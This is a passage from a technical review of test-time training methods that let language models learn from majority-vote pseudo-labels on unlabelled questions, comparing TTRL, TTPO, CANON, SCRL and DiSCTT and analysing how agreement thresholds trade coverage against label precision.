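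ScPO beat fine-tuning by 7 points and came within half a point of training on true answers. It needs disagreement, though, because when all the solutions to a question agree, none can be the losing one in the pair. Disagreement becomes rarer as training makes the model more consistent, so Prasad and colleagues sampled 8 extra solutions at a higher temperature to find losing ones. Haoyu Wang and colleagues also use DPO on majority votes, but they draw new pairs from the current model as training goes on.

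Training on a pair chosen by final answer can still reward bad reasoning. In *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025) had a stronger model check the reasoning behind answers to GPQA questions. Solutions with high-agreement answers often contained errors even when the answer was correct. They instead ranked solutions by the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether the reasoning and answer were correct. Compared with ranking by votes, this raised greedy accuracy by 1.8 and 3.2 points on GPQA for two models, and by 1.5 and 1.2 points on another multiple-choice science benchmark. It did not improve accuracy on the hardest MATH questions (−0.5 and 0.0). This pattern is consistent with the method's purpose, since faulty reasoning is much more likely to reach the right letter by luck than the right number.

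### One step of test-time reinforcement learning

In one training step, TTRL, the method of Zuo and colleagues, does the following for each question:

1. It samples 64 solutions from the current model and finds the majority answer.
2. It keeps 32 of the 64 for the update, which saves computation without making the vote noisier.
3. It gives each of the 32 a reward of 1 if its answer matches the majority answer and 0 if it doesn't.
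4. It converts the rewards into advantages, the numbers that say how strongly to raise or lower each solution's probability, and updates the weights.

The program takes a new majority vote each time a question comes up, so the question's pseudo-label can change. Zuo and colleagues ran this for 80 episodes on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 and for 10 episodes on the 500 questions of MATH-500.

The fourth step uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The simple update described earlier uses $r_i-\bar r$, the reward minus the average reward of the group. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

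$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage. It averages over the tokens in each solution, so long solutions don't count for more, and it limits how much the objective can gain from changing a solution's probability in one step.

As a made-up example, suppose 12 of the 64 solutions share the majority answer, and 6 of those 12 end up among the 32. The average reward is 6/32, or 0.19, and the standard deviation is 0.39. Each of the 6 agreeing solutions gets an advantage of +2.08, and each of the 26 others gets −0.48. The positive advantages sum to about +12.5 and the negative ones to about −12.5, so they cancel out.

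### What the normalisation does

When rewards are 0 or 1, the advantages depend only on the fraction $f$ of the group that earns a reward. The average reward is $f$ and its variance is $f(1-f)$, so a rewarded solution gets

$$A^+=\frac{1-f}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}},\qquad\text{and an unrewarded one gets}\qquad A^-=-\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}}.$$

The total push on the rewarded solutions is their fraction times the advantage of each, $f\sqrt{(1-f)/f}=\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Li, Lan and Qi (2026) derive the same factor in *When Right Meets Wrong* by rewriting the GRPO objective as a contrast between rewarded and unrewarded solutions. The last column below shows the push without dividing by the standard deviation.

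| Fraction rewarded, $f$ | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not | Total push, GRPO | Total push, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 1/4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 1/2 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3/4 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 15/16 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

A question has the largest total effect on training when half of its sampled solutions give the majority answer. A weak majority has a smaller total effect, but that effect is concentrated on a few solutions, each of which is strongly reinforced. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards also makes weak majorities count for more relative to strong ones. Without the division, an even split has 4.3 times the effect of a 1/16 majority, and with it only 2.1 times. *What If Consensus Lies?* identifies this emphasis on weak majorities as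 a weakness of TTRL, because they are the most likely to be wrong.

When all the solutions agree, the formula gives 0/0. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, adds a small constant to the variance, which makes the advantage exactly zero. DAPO, the GRPO variant used in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), drops groups in which every reward is the same. Either way, a unanimous question contributes nothing to the update. Some programs estimate the standard deviation with $N-1$ instead of $N$, as *SPPO* (2026) does. This shrinks the advantages slightly, so with 16 solutions an advantage of 3.87 becomes 3.75.

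The other end of the table matters late in training. According to *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026), as GRPO raises a model's accuracy, most advantages shrink towards zero while the few remaining failures get large negative ones. These failures are real errors when the labels are true, but with pseudo-labels, a solution marked as a failure may be correct. If 31 of 32 solutions give the same wrong answer, the one correct solution gets an advantage of −5.57.

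Mroueh also proves that repeated updates in an idealised version of GRPO raise the probability of earning the reward above its starting value. Majority voting rewards whichever answer wins the vote, so the result applies equally to a wrong answer for as long as it keeps winning.

### TTRL's results

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each benchmark's unlabelled questions and tested it on the same questions. The table shows single-sample accuracy (in percent) before and after training.

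| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

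Most later work starts from these 2025 results. The gains in maths are large. On AMC, the smallest model's single-sample accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than that of its original 16-sample vote. Training on a fixed set of votes would normally limit the model to the accuracy of those votes. TTRL can exceed that limit because each new vote comes from a better model. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved along nearly the same curve whether its rewards came from the vote or from the true answers.

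Some of the improvement probably doesn't come from better mathematics. When Zuo and colleagues trained the 1.5B model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy on the easiest level rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, while the average solution shrank from 2,339 tokens (fragments of text) to 624. Before training, the model did worse on the easiest level than on the middle one (36.3%), which suggests that something other than difficulty was lowering its accuracy. A likely cause is that solutions ran on until they hit the limit of 3,072 tokens. Gkountouras and colleagues also point to experiments in which reinforcement learning on Qwen models produced large maths gains even from random rewards, though the same rewards largely failed on other model families.

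Accuracy on GPQA improved far less than on the maths benchmarks, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse on it.

### Can rewards be more accurate than labels?

TTRL worked on AIME 2024 even though its pseudo-labels, the majority answers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, were correct on only 37% of questions at the start of training. At that point, 92% of the individual rewards still matched those the true answers would have given. Zuo and colleagues call the reason a "lucky hit". A wrong solution correctly gets a reward of 0 as long as its answer differs from the pseudo-label, even if the pseudo-label is also wrong. The untrained model's most common answer accounted for only 16.6% of its solutions, so most wrong solutions differed from it.

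In an invented example, a model answers a question ten times. The correct answer is 73, but the model gives 25 twice, 73 once, and seven other wrong answers once each. The pseudo-label is therefore 25, the most common answer, even though it is wrong.

| Answers | Reward from the vote | Reward from the true answer | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (two solutions) | 1 | 0 | +2.0 each |
| 73 (one solution) | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
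| Seven other wrong answers | 0 | 0 | −0.5 each |

Seven of the ten rewards are right, but all seven are zeros given to scattered wrong answers. The only positive rewards go to a wrong answer, and the correct solution gets the same penalty as those seven. The advantages have a total magnitude of 8.0, of which 4.5 pushes the model in the wrong direction.

Reward accuracy is also high by default when a model is usually wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved AIME questions 12.9% of the time, so giving every solution a reward of 0 would be right about 87% of the time. Rewards based on the vote were right 92% of the time. Compared with giving only zeros, each correct solution that earns a 1 adds to reward accuracy and each wrong one subtracts from it, so rewarded correct solutions outnumber rewarded wrong ones by about 5% of all solutions. Together they make up 16.6% of all solutions, so roughly 11% were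 correct and rewarded and 6% were wrong and rewarded. Nearly two thirds of the positive rewards therefore went to correct solutions. This estimate is rough, partly because the 12.9% comes from sampling at a lower temperature than training used.

About two thirds of the rewarded solutions were correct, although only 37% of the majority answers were, because correct majorities were larger. On these figures, they held about 29% of the solutions to their questions, against 9% for wrong ones. This explains TTRL's success better than the zero rewards given to scattered wrong answers do. GRPO's normalisation reduces the advantage of larger majorities. If every question in each group had its group's average share, correct majorities would get about 59% of the total push without the division by the standard deviation and 48% with it. Accuracy still tripled, perhaps because correct solutions to different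 questions share methods, so their updates reinforce each other, while scattered mistakes have little in common.

Lucky hits help much less on multiple-choice questions, because wrong answers are spread over only a few options. If a model guesses evenly among four options, the pseudo-label is wrong on 75% of questions, and on those questions about half of the solutions still get the right reward. Overall reward accuracy is then about 62%, lower than the 75% from giving every solution 0. For models that start close to guessing, this would predict weak results like TTRL's on GPQA.

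### Treating disagreement as the safer signal

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TTPO*, build on the difference between rewarding solutions that agree with the pseudo-label and penalising those that disagree. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2026, where the pseudo-label was wrong on about 85% of questions. Even on those questions, about 79% of the solutions that disagreed with it were also wrong. Penalising disagreement is therefore usually right, even though rewarding agreement usually isn't.

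TTPO (test-time policy optimization) samples 64 solutions and keeps 4 that agree with the majority answer and 4 that disagree. The disagreeing solutions get the negative GRPO advantage, $-\sqrt{f/(1-f)}$, where $f$ is the fraction of samples that agree with the majority. It applies only to the half of their fragments that look most like confident errors. The agreeing solutions get no reward. Instead, the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has the majority answer in its prompt and reasons at length before answering ("thinking" mode). This removes the +3.87 advantage that GRPO gives each solution in a weak majority, but keeps the −0.26 for solutions that disagree.

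| Model | Untrained | TTRL | TTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.0 | 40.2 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.4 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.7 | 63.0 | 65.3 |

The figures are average percentage accuracy on three maths competitions. For both methods, Aozhe Wang and colleagues report the best checkpoint (saved version of the model) from each run, and identifying it requires the true answers. The gains are therefore the most that a user without labels could hope for.

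Most of the 1.7B model's 11-point gain on AIME 2026 came from imitating a copy of itself in thinking mode. Imitating a copy that saw no answer raised its score from 37.8% to 45.7%. Showing the copy the majority answer, and imitating it only on solutions that agreed with that answer, gave 46.7%. Adding the penalties gave 48.9%, 2.2 points more, which is less than one question out of 30.

Penalising disagreement was usually correct because most of the model's solutions to these questions were wrong. Disagreeing solutions were always wrong when the pseudo-label was right, and 79% of them were wrong when it was wrong. If every question counts equally, they were wrong about 82% of the time (0.15 × 100% + 0.85 × 79%). Agreeing solutions were wrong 85% of the time, so disagreement was hardly a sign of error. Giving every solution a reward of zero would have been correct about as often as penalising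 only those that disagreed.

In a further test on AIME 2026, replacing the pseudo-labels with true answers made TTPO worse. Aozhe Wang and colleagues explain this with the GRPO arithmetic. When the model almost never solves a question, few solutions match the true answer, so $f$ and the penalties for failed solutions are close to zero. With one match in 64, each failed solution gets only −0.13. Some solutions always match the majority answer, so training on it keeps changing the weights, though not always in the right direction.

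### Imitating a copy that has seen a solution

CANON, the method of Gkountouras and colleagues, relies on imitation alone. From the 32 solutions sampled for each question, it takes those that reach the majority answer and picks the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token. A frozen copy of the model receives a prompt containing the question and this solution, which the prompt presents as correct. Without generating text, the copy reads each of the 32 sampled solutions and computes the probability of every possible next token at each position.

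The model in training sees only the question. Its loss is the gap between its own probabilities $p$ and the copy's probabilities $q$, averaged over all positions in all 32 solutions. The gap is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$D(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{m(v)}+\tfrac12\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{m(v)},\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q),$$

where $v$ runs over all possible fragments. It is zero when the two agree and never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, so a single position can't dominate the update. If the model gives two candidate fragments probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the copy gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the gap is 0.13.

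In the restaurant example, one solution left out the appetizer and answered 96. TTRL would lower the probability of that whole text evenly, including the correct multiplication of the entrees. A copy of the model given a solution ending in 108 should assign similar probabilities to most of the text and differ mainly where the text omits the 10 dollars, so most of the correction would fall there.

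Gkountouras and colleagues trained on the same 83 AMC questions each time and changed only the copy's prompt, to find out what the prompt needs to include.

| What the copy sees besides the question | Single-sample accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Placeholder text with no content | 66.6% |
| The majority answer without a solution | 69.5% |
| An agreeing solution to a different question | 69.9% |
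| An agreeing solution to the same question (CANON) | 76.5% |
| A solution checked against the true answer | 76.9% |

The untrained model scored 66.0%, so about two thirds of CANON's gain depends on the reasoning in the solution, not just its final answer. The solutions that lost the vote also matter, since accuracy fell to 73.0% when the model imitated the copy only on solutions that agreed with the majority. The copy also has to stay frozen. In a run on a different set of questions, the copy changed along with the model, and within a few updates every solution ran to the length limit without reaching an answer.

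### The methods on the same 83 questions

In July 2026, Gkountouras and colleagues published a comparison of all four approaches on the 83 AMC questions, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 throughout. SCRL is the method from *What If Consensus Lies?*, which rewards the majority answer only when agreement is strong enough. The last two rows use true answers and are included for reference.

| Method | GPU-hours | Single-sample accuracy |
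|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 66.0% |
| ScPO (preference pairs) | 1.0 | 66.4% |
| Fine-tuning on majority solutions | 1.4 | 66.5% |
| TTRL | 8.1 | 70.3% |
| SCRL | 9.8 | 71.0% |
| CANON | 1.2 | 76.5% |
| GRPO with true answers, 60 steps | 6.4 | 71.7% |
| GRPO with true answers, 180 steps | 19.2 | 79.6% |

Fine-tuning and ScPO had little effect on the model because both in effect learned from only about a dozen questions, compared with thousands on GSM8K. ScPO found 12 usable pairs, because 44 of the 83 questions were unanimous and another 27 had a majority answer with less than half of the votes. Fine-tuning kept 56 questions, which matches the 44 unanimous ones plus the 12, and trained on 1,661 solutions. About 85% of those solutions would then come from questions that the model already answered the same way all 32 times, so training on them should have almost no effect. Extra rounds didn't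 solve the problem. Three rounds of fine-tuning with fresh samples reached 68.3%, and a second round of ScPO found 3 pairs and ended at 66.0%.

TTRL gained 4.3 points here, compared with 32.5 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AMC in 2025. The newer model started at 66.0% instead of 35.6%, so it had less room to improve and presumably fewer faults, such as unfinished solutions, for training to remove. With true answers and a similar amount of training, GRPO gained only 1.4 points more than TTRL, so wrong pseudo-labels weren't the main limit.

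CANON's lead over TTRL is 6.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 9.9, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. However, CANON's developers ran the comparison, and they tuned CANON's learning rate on separate questions while running TTRL with its published settings. TTRL may also have needed more time, since GRPO with true answers gained another 8 points between steps 60 and 180, but Gkountouras and colleagues report that TTRL stayed below CANON at every budget they tried. On AIME 2024, TTRL's best checkpoint reached 39.3% and CANON reached 44.6%.

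Aozhe Wang and colleagues object that imitation magnifies label errors, since a wrong reward misleads the model once per solution, while a wrong solution in the copy's prompt misleads it at every fragment. Training on majority answers does lose more accuracy when fewer of them are correct. On AMC, where 83% of majority answers were correct, showing the copy a checked solution instead of a majority one raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, which is within the noise. On GPQA, where 62% were correct, it raised accuracy by 7.9 points, from 54.6% to 62.5%.

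## Setting the agreement threshold

Wrong pseudo-labels reduced CANON's performance only slightly on AMC but a lot on GPQA. An agreement threshold is the usual way to keep them out of training, but raising it also removes correct ones.

### Coverage against precision

Gkountouras and colleagues published counts that quantify this trade-off. They pooled twelve CANON runs across three models, each of which trained and scored a model on the same questions, for a total of 1,493 observations, one per question per run. They sorted these by whether the untrained model's majority answer was correct and whether its agreement was at least 0.5. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

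| Majority answer | Agreement | Observations | Average gain in single-sample accuracy | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 or more | 875 | +4.3 points | 39% |
| Correct | Below 0.5 | 239 | +21.5 points | 53% |
| Wrong | Below 0.5 | 338 | +2.6 points | 9% |
| Wrong | 0.5 or more | 41 | −3.0 points | −1% |

Accepting every majority answer gives full coverage, and 1,114 of the 1,493 labels are correct, a precision of 75%. A threshold of 0.5 reduces coverage to 61% (916 answers) but raises precision to 96% (875 correct). It discards 338 wrong labels and 239 correct ones, about a fifth of all the correct labels.

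Overall precision can be misleading when deciding whether to lower a threshold, because it can hide how many of the added labels are wrong. Removing a threshold of 0.5 lowers precision from 96% to 75%, but only 41% of the 577 added labels are correct. The decision depends on how training on mostly wrong labels affects the model. In these runs, those 577 labels account for 62% of the total gain.

This doesn't show that the wrong labels helped, because each run trained on all of its questions together, and a question with a wrong label may have improved through what the model learned from the others. The counts also depend on the mix of benchmarks. The question sets total 1,493 only if MATH500 is counted once, so a third of the observations come from a set on which majority answers are nearly always correct. The agreement figures come from solutions sampled at temperature 0.6 for evaluation.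 CANON trains on solutions sampled at temperature 1.0, which usually agree less, so a threshold of 0.5 during training would accept fewer questions.

In a finer breakdown by agreement alone, the gains were between 15.6 and 17.6 points for agreement from 0.2 to 0.8, 8.0 points for agreement below 0.2, and only 1.0 point for agreement above 0.8, where about half of the observations lie. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore have kept mostly questions with little left to gain.

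### Kinds of rule

**Fixed cutoff.** Let $n_1$ be the number of votes for the majority answer and $N$ the number of sampled solutions. The rule accepts the answer if

$$\frac{n_1}{N}\ge\tau,$$

which requires $\tau N$ votes, rounded up. DiSCTT, the method of Moradi and Mudur, uses a cutoff of 45% with 8 solutions. Since 45% of 8 is 3.6, an answer needs 4 votes. Agreement among 8 solutions can only be a multiple of 0.125, so every cutoff above 0.375 and up to 0.5 gives the same rule.

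Counting solutions without a usable answer in $N$ lowers agreement and can keep a question below the threshold. If 7 of 16 solutions agree and 4 have no usable answer, agreement is 0.44 with those 4 included and 0.58 without them. Gkountouras and colleagues include them.

Below the cutoff, DiSCTT's reinforcement learning still rewards the majority answer, so a wrong weak majority still influences the weights. The cutoff mainly saves computation, because fine-tuning is much cheaper. Adapting a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to MMLU took about 124 hours, against 241 for TTRL. After every 2 passes of fine-tuning and 10 of reinforcement learning, the program samples again and redoes the split. Averaged over models, the same cutoff sends very different shares of each benchmark to fine-tuning:

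| Benchmark | Questions at or above 45% agreement |
|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% |
| AMC | 25.0% |
| GPQA | 28.8% |
| MATH-500 | 47.0% |
| HotpotQA | 58.3% |
| MMLU | 67.1% |

The GPQA figure is surprisingly low, since about 45% of four-option questions would pass even if the models guessed at random, and any real preference among the options would raise that share. Either many solutions ended without a usable letter, or the models had to answer without seeing the options. Moradi and Mudur's ablations vary the reward and training method but not the cutoff, so they give no evidence that 45% is a good choice.

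**Cutoff plus margin.** A cutoff below one half can accept an answer that barely beats the runner-up. SCRL, the method from *What If Consensus Lies?*, therefore also requires a lead. With $n_2$ votes for the second most common answer, it accepts the majority answer if

$$\frac{n_1}{N}\ge 0.375\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{n_1-n_2}{N}>0.125.$$

With 64 solutions, an answer needs at least 24 votes and a lead of at least 9 over the runner-up. An answer with 26 votes fails if the runner-up has 19, but one with 24 votes passes if the runner-up has 15. With 32 solutions, an answer needs at least 12 votes and a lead of at least 5.

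SCRL also gives negative labels, on the reasoning that a wrong answer to a hard question is easier to identify than the right one. An answer gets a negative label if fewer than 12.5% of solutions reach it (at most 7 of 64) and those solutions have at least average entropy for the question. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so high entropy means the model was unsure as it wrote. For Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2024, average entropy was 0.208 in correct solutions and 0.288 in incorrect ones. The gap was smaller on MATH-500, with 0.245 for correct solutions and 0.272 for incorrect ones.

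Solutions with an accepted answer earn a reward equal to that answer's vote share. Solutions with a negative label earn their vote share minus 0.125, which is below zero, and the rest earn zero. A small extra term penalises high entropy.

If no answer passes the threshold, SCRL gives no positive label, but training can still raise the probability of solutions that reached the rejected majority answer. Suppose 8 of the 32 solutions used in the update have negative labels, each with a reward of −0.08, and the other 24 get zero. Without the entropy term, GRPO's normalisation turns these rewards into advantages of −1.73 for the 8 and +0.58 for the 24. The solutions with the majority answer are among the 24, so training raises their probability, though no more than that of the other zero-reward solutions.

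Another option is to rank the questions by agreement and accept a set share, such as the top half. This fixes coverage and lets precision vary, whereas a fixed cutoff lets both vary. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan, 2026) uses a rule of this kind to adapt BERT, a small text classifier, to new collections of hate speech. The method compares BERT's probability that a post is hateful with a larger language model's, counts the posts on which the two differ by at most 0.15, and keeps that many posts from the top of a ranking by a second measure of disagreement.

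Ranking questions by vote agreement is awkward because many of them tie. In the ScPO run on AMC, the top 40% would be an arbitrary 33 of the 44 unanimous questions, and fine-tuning gains almost nothing from unanimous questions. Ranking also requires having all the questions at once, which isn't possible when they arrive in a stream.

Training raises agreement, so a fixed cutoff becomes easier to pass. CANON raised average agreement on AMC from 0.68 to 0.81, while vote accuracy rose only from 83.1% to 85.5%. ScPO therefore raises the cutoff from 0.5 in the first round to 0.7 in the second.

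Research on image classification produced cutoffs that adjust themselves. *FlexMatch* (2021) starts from FixMatch's fixed cutoff and lowers it for classes that the network has not yet learned well, judging by how many images in each class pass. *FreeMatch* (2022) starts the cutoff at chance level and moves it towards the network's average confidence on unlabelled images:

$$\tau_t=\lambda\,\tau_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)\,\bar c_t,$$

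where $\bar c_t$ is the average confidence at step $t$ and $\lambda$, just below 1, controls how slowly the cutoff moves. For a language model, average agreement could take the place of $\bar c_t$. FlexMatch's adjustment is harder to carry over, because test questions don't fall into a fixed list of classes.

Both methods rely on accuracy rising with confidence. Haoyu Wang and colleagues describe a run on AIME 2025 in which agreement approached 100% while nearly all the pseudo-labels stayed wrong. By then no threshold would have helped, because a unanimous answer passes any threshold.

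**Weights instead of a cutoff.** A program can also accept every majority answer and give weak ones less influence. ScPO does this with its vote-margin weight. PC-Dr.DPO, the method of Haoyu Wang and colleagues, does something subtler. It builds 8 pairs per question, each with a solution that reached the pseudo-label and one that didn't. For pair $i$, let $\nu_i$ be the probability that DPO's formula gives to the correct ordering of the pair, counting the pseudo-label as correct. The pair's weight is

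$$w_i=\frac{\nu_i^{1/\beta}}{\sum_k \nu_k^{1/\beta}},\qquad \beta=2\times\text{agreement}.$$

Low agreement gives a small $\beta$, which puts more weight on pairs that the model already ranks the way the pseudo-label does. These pairs produce smaller updates because DPO scales each pair's update in proportion to $1-\nu_i$.

The effect is mild. Suppose three pairs have $\nu$ of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 (invented values). Their weights are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 at 90% agreement, and 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21 at 25% agreement. The total push is only about 4% smaller at 25% agreement. At the start of each update the weights are equal, because the model is still identical to the reference copy and every $\nu_i$ is 0.5. Each question also counts equally in the average over questions, whatever its agreement.

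The measured benefit is surprisingly large for such a gentle rule. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, replacing the agreement-based $\beta$ with a constant lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH500. The AMC difference is about three questions, and each setting has only one score, so some of the difference may be variation between runs.

### Evidence for and against a cutoff

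The best evidence for strict selection comes from SCRL's experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 64 solutions per question. The table combines two sweeps and gives single-sample accuracy in percent.

| Minimum vote share | Required lead | Negative label below | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 19.2 | 64.5 | 85.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 19.0 | 66.6 | 85.4 |
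| 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 22.1 | 66.3 | 85.0 |
| 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 22.8 | 67.5 | 86.2 |
| 0.375 | none | 0.125 | 18.8 | 66.5 | not given |
| 0.375 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 18.8 | 68.8 | not given |
| 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 22.6 | 65.6 | not given |

Raising the minimum from 16 votes to 24 improved accuracy on AIME 2025 from 19.0% to 22.8%. TTRL without any selection also scored 19.0%. Dropping the lead requirement cancels the gain from the higher minimum.

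However, the AIME 2025 scores fall into two clusters, around 19 and 22.5. One question out of 30 is worth 3.3 points, so the pattern could come from a single question that the model learned to answer in some runs and not in others. The differences on AMC are also small. The main setting scores 67.5% in one sweep and 68.5% in the other, so a one-point gap means little. The sweeps also stop at a minimum of 0.375, so it is unclear whether 0.5 would do better or worse.

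A separate ablation used Qwen2.5-3B with 32 solutions per question:

| Version | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.9 | 23.2 |
| TTRL | 2.6 | 39.4 |
| SCRL | 8.4 | 41.5 |
| SCRL accepting every majority answer | 3.9 | 41.8 |
| SCRL without negative labels | 1.2 | 37.7 |
| SCRL with negative labels for all rare answers, whatever their entropy | 3.6 | 39.3 |

Removing the selection rule lowered the AIME 2025 score by 4.5 points, little more than one question, and raised the AMC score by 0.3 points. Removing the negative labels gave worse results on both. Selection without negative labels scored 1.2% on AIME 2025, below the untrained model, which suggests that a strict cutoff works badly if the model has nothing else to learn from.

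On Minerva, a set of physics-heavy quantitative problems, SCRL did worse than TTRL with one model and much better with another. With the 3B model and 64 solutions, SCRL scored 29.5% and TTRL 33.5%. SCRL's developers explain that the model knows too little physics to produce a concentrated vote, so the rule often gives no positive label. Correct answers written with different rounding or in different forms split the vote further. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same questions, TTRL's accuracy peaked at 10.8% and then fell, while SCRL reached 43.1%. This is by far the largest effect in the experiments, but it compares the whole of SCRL with TTRL, so the gain can't all be credited to the cutoff.

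The main evidence against a cutoff comes from CANON. When Gkountouras and colleagues trained only on AMC questions with agreement of at least 0.5, accuracy after training was 72.1%, compared with 76.5% without the cutoff. Repeat runs of the standard recipe differed by less than a percentage point, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. For reinforcement learning on AMC, selection and weighting made almost no difference. SCRL scored less than a percentage point above TTRL, and TTRL-Guard, which gives less weight to rewards from unreliable majorities, scored between them at 70.5%.

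### Why the results disagree

The right threshold depends partly on the update method. GRPO gives large advantages to the few solutions behind a weak majority, so a wrong label at low agreement can push the model strongly in the wrong direction. CANON's loss doesn't amplify these solutions, and its gains on weakly held answers were large when the answer was correct and still slightly positive when it was wrong. With fine-tuning, the problem is that a cutoff above one half removes the questions near 50% agreement, which change the model most.

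DiSCTT keeps training on rejected questions with reinforcement learning, and SCRL still uses their negative labels, but CANON's gate discards the questions entirely. At 32 solutions per question, 56 of the 83 AMC questions reach agreement of 0.5 at the training temperature, so the gate removed about a third of the training data. CANON normally makes about 13 weight updates on AMC, and with the same batch size the gated run would have made about 9. Some of the 4.4-point loss may come from less training, regardless of the quality of the discarded labels.

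The harder the questions are for a model, the more often its weak majorities are wrong. Qwen2.5-3B solves 2% of AIME 2025 questions before training, so when its solutions disagree widely, the most common answer is very likely wrong. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model in the CANON experiment, solves 66% of AMC questions, and a weak majority from it has a much better chance of being right. That chance is 41% in the pooled counts across five benchmarks. On AMC with the 3B model, SCRL's selection rule changed accuracy by only 0.3 points, probably because the labels it removed included enough correct ones to offset the benefit of removing wrong ones.

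A cutoff separates questions more accurately when the model samples more solutions per question. If the rule requires 45% agreement and the model samples 8 solutions, a question with true agreement of 30% wrongly passes 19% of the time, and one with true agreement of 60% wrongly fails 17% of the time. With 64 solutions, each error happens less than 1% of the time. A strict rule can compensate for noisy votes, and SCRL's advantage over TTRL on AIME 2025 was larger with 32 solutions than with 64 (10.1 points against 3.8 for the 7B maths model, and 5.8 against 3.8 for the 3B model). But the 7B model also scored higher with 32 solutions (26.9%) than with 64 (22.8%), which is hard to explain except as noise.

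### Choosing a cutoff without labels

A program can measure coverage without labels by sampling solutions to the test questions, counting the votes and listing how many questions each threshold would accept. Measuring precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, requires labels.

Splitting each question's 64 solutions into two halves and taking a majority vote in each gives partial information about precision. If a question has only one correct answer and the two halves choose different answers, at least one half is wrong. If the halves disagree on 12% of questions, then at least 6% of the 32-solution votes are wrong. This is only a lower limit on the error rate, because a systematic mistake can win in both halves.

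For multiple-choice questions, chance also sets a minimum. These are the probabilities that some option gets enough votes when a model guesses at random among four:

| Votes required | Random guessing passes |
|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 45% |
| 5 of 8 | 11% |
| 6 of 8 | 1.7% |
| 24 of 64 | 7% |

The last row covers SCRL's minimum vote share only, and the required lead reduces the figure further.

The most direct way to estimate precision is to use labelled questions from outside the test set, much as Tong and Gong used a small validation set to place their cutoff. The estimate is rough unless the set is fairly large. For example, if 90 of 100 accepted answers are correct, the standard error is 3 percentage points. Precision should also be estimated separately for each range of agreement, because the choice of cutoff concerns the questions near it.

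The labelled questions have to resemble the test questions, because the same cutoff can give very different precision on different data. Shubeli and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 label posts from three hate-speech collections, and kept the labels it gave a probability of at least 0.85. Of those, 7.3% were wrong in one collection, 24.2% in another and 35.2% in the third. In the third, 99% of the errors were harmless posts marked as hateful, a systematic bias that a higher cutoff might not remove. When they applied the same cutoff to BERT's confidence, no post passed in two of the six experiments. These cutoffs apply to model probabilities rather than vote shares, but the precision of the answers Tong and Gong accepted by vote also varied between benchmarks.

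Some researchers adjust the cutoff to keep enough data. Moradi, Mudur and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Self-Improvement of Large Language Models by Test-time Training*, score each solution with a separately trained verifier model and fine-tune on the best one if its score reaches a cutoff. They set the cutoff at 0.99 for GSM8K and MATH-500 but lowered it to 0.9 for AIME, where the higher value would have discarded most questions. Lowering the cutoff this way requires no labels, but it relaxes the standard on the benchmark where the model is most often wrong.

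Choosing the cutoff by its score on the test questions uses labels, because the score is computed from the true answers. In transductive adaptation the leak is direct. Suppose a cutoff of 0.4 scores best because it happens to exclude two wrong majority answers that 0.3 lets in. Picking 0.4 uses the true answers to those two questions to correct the training data, and the model is then scored on the same two questions.

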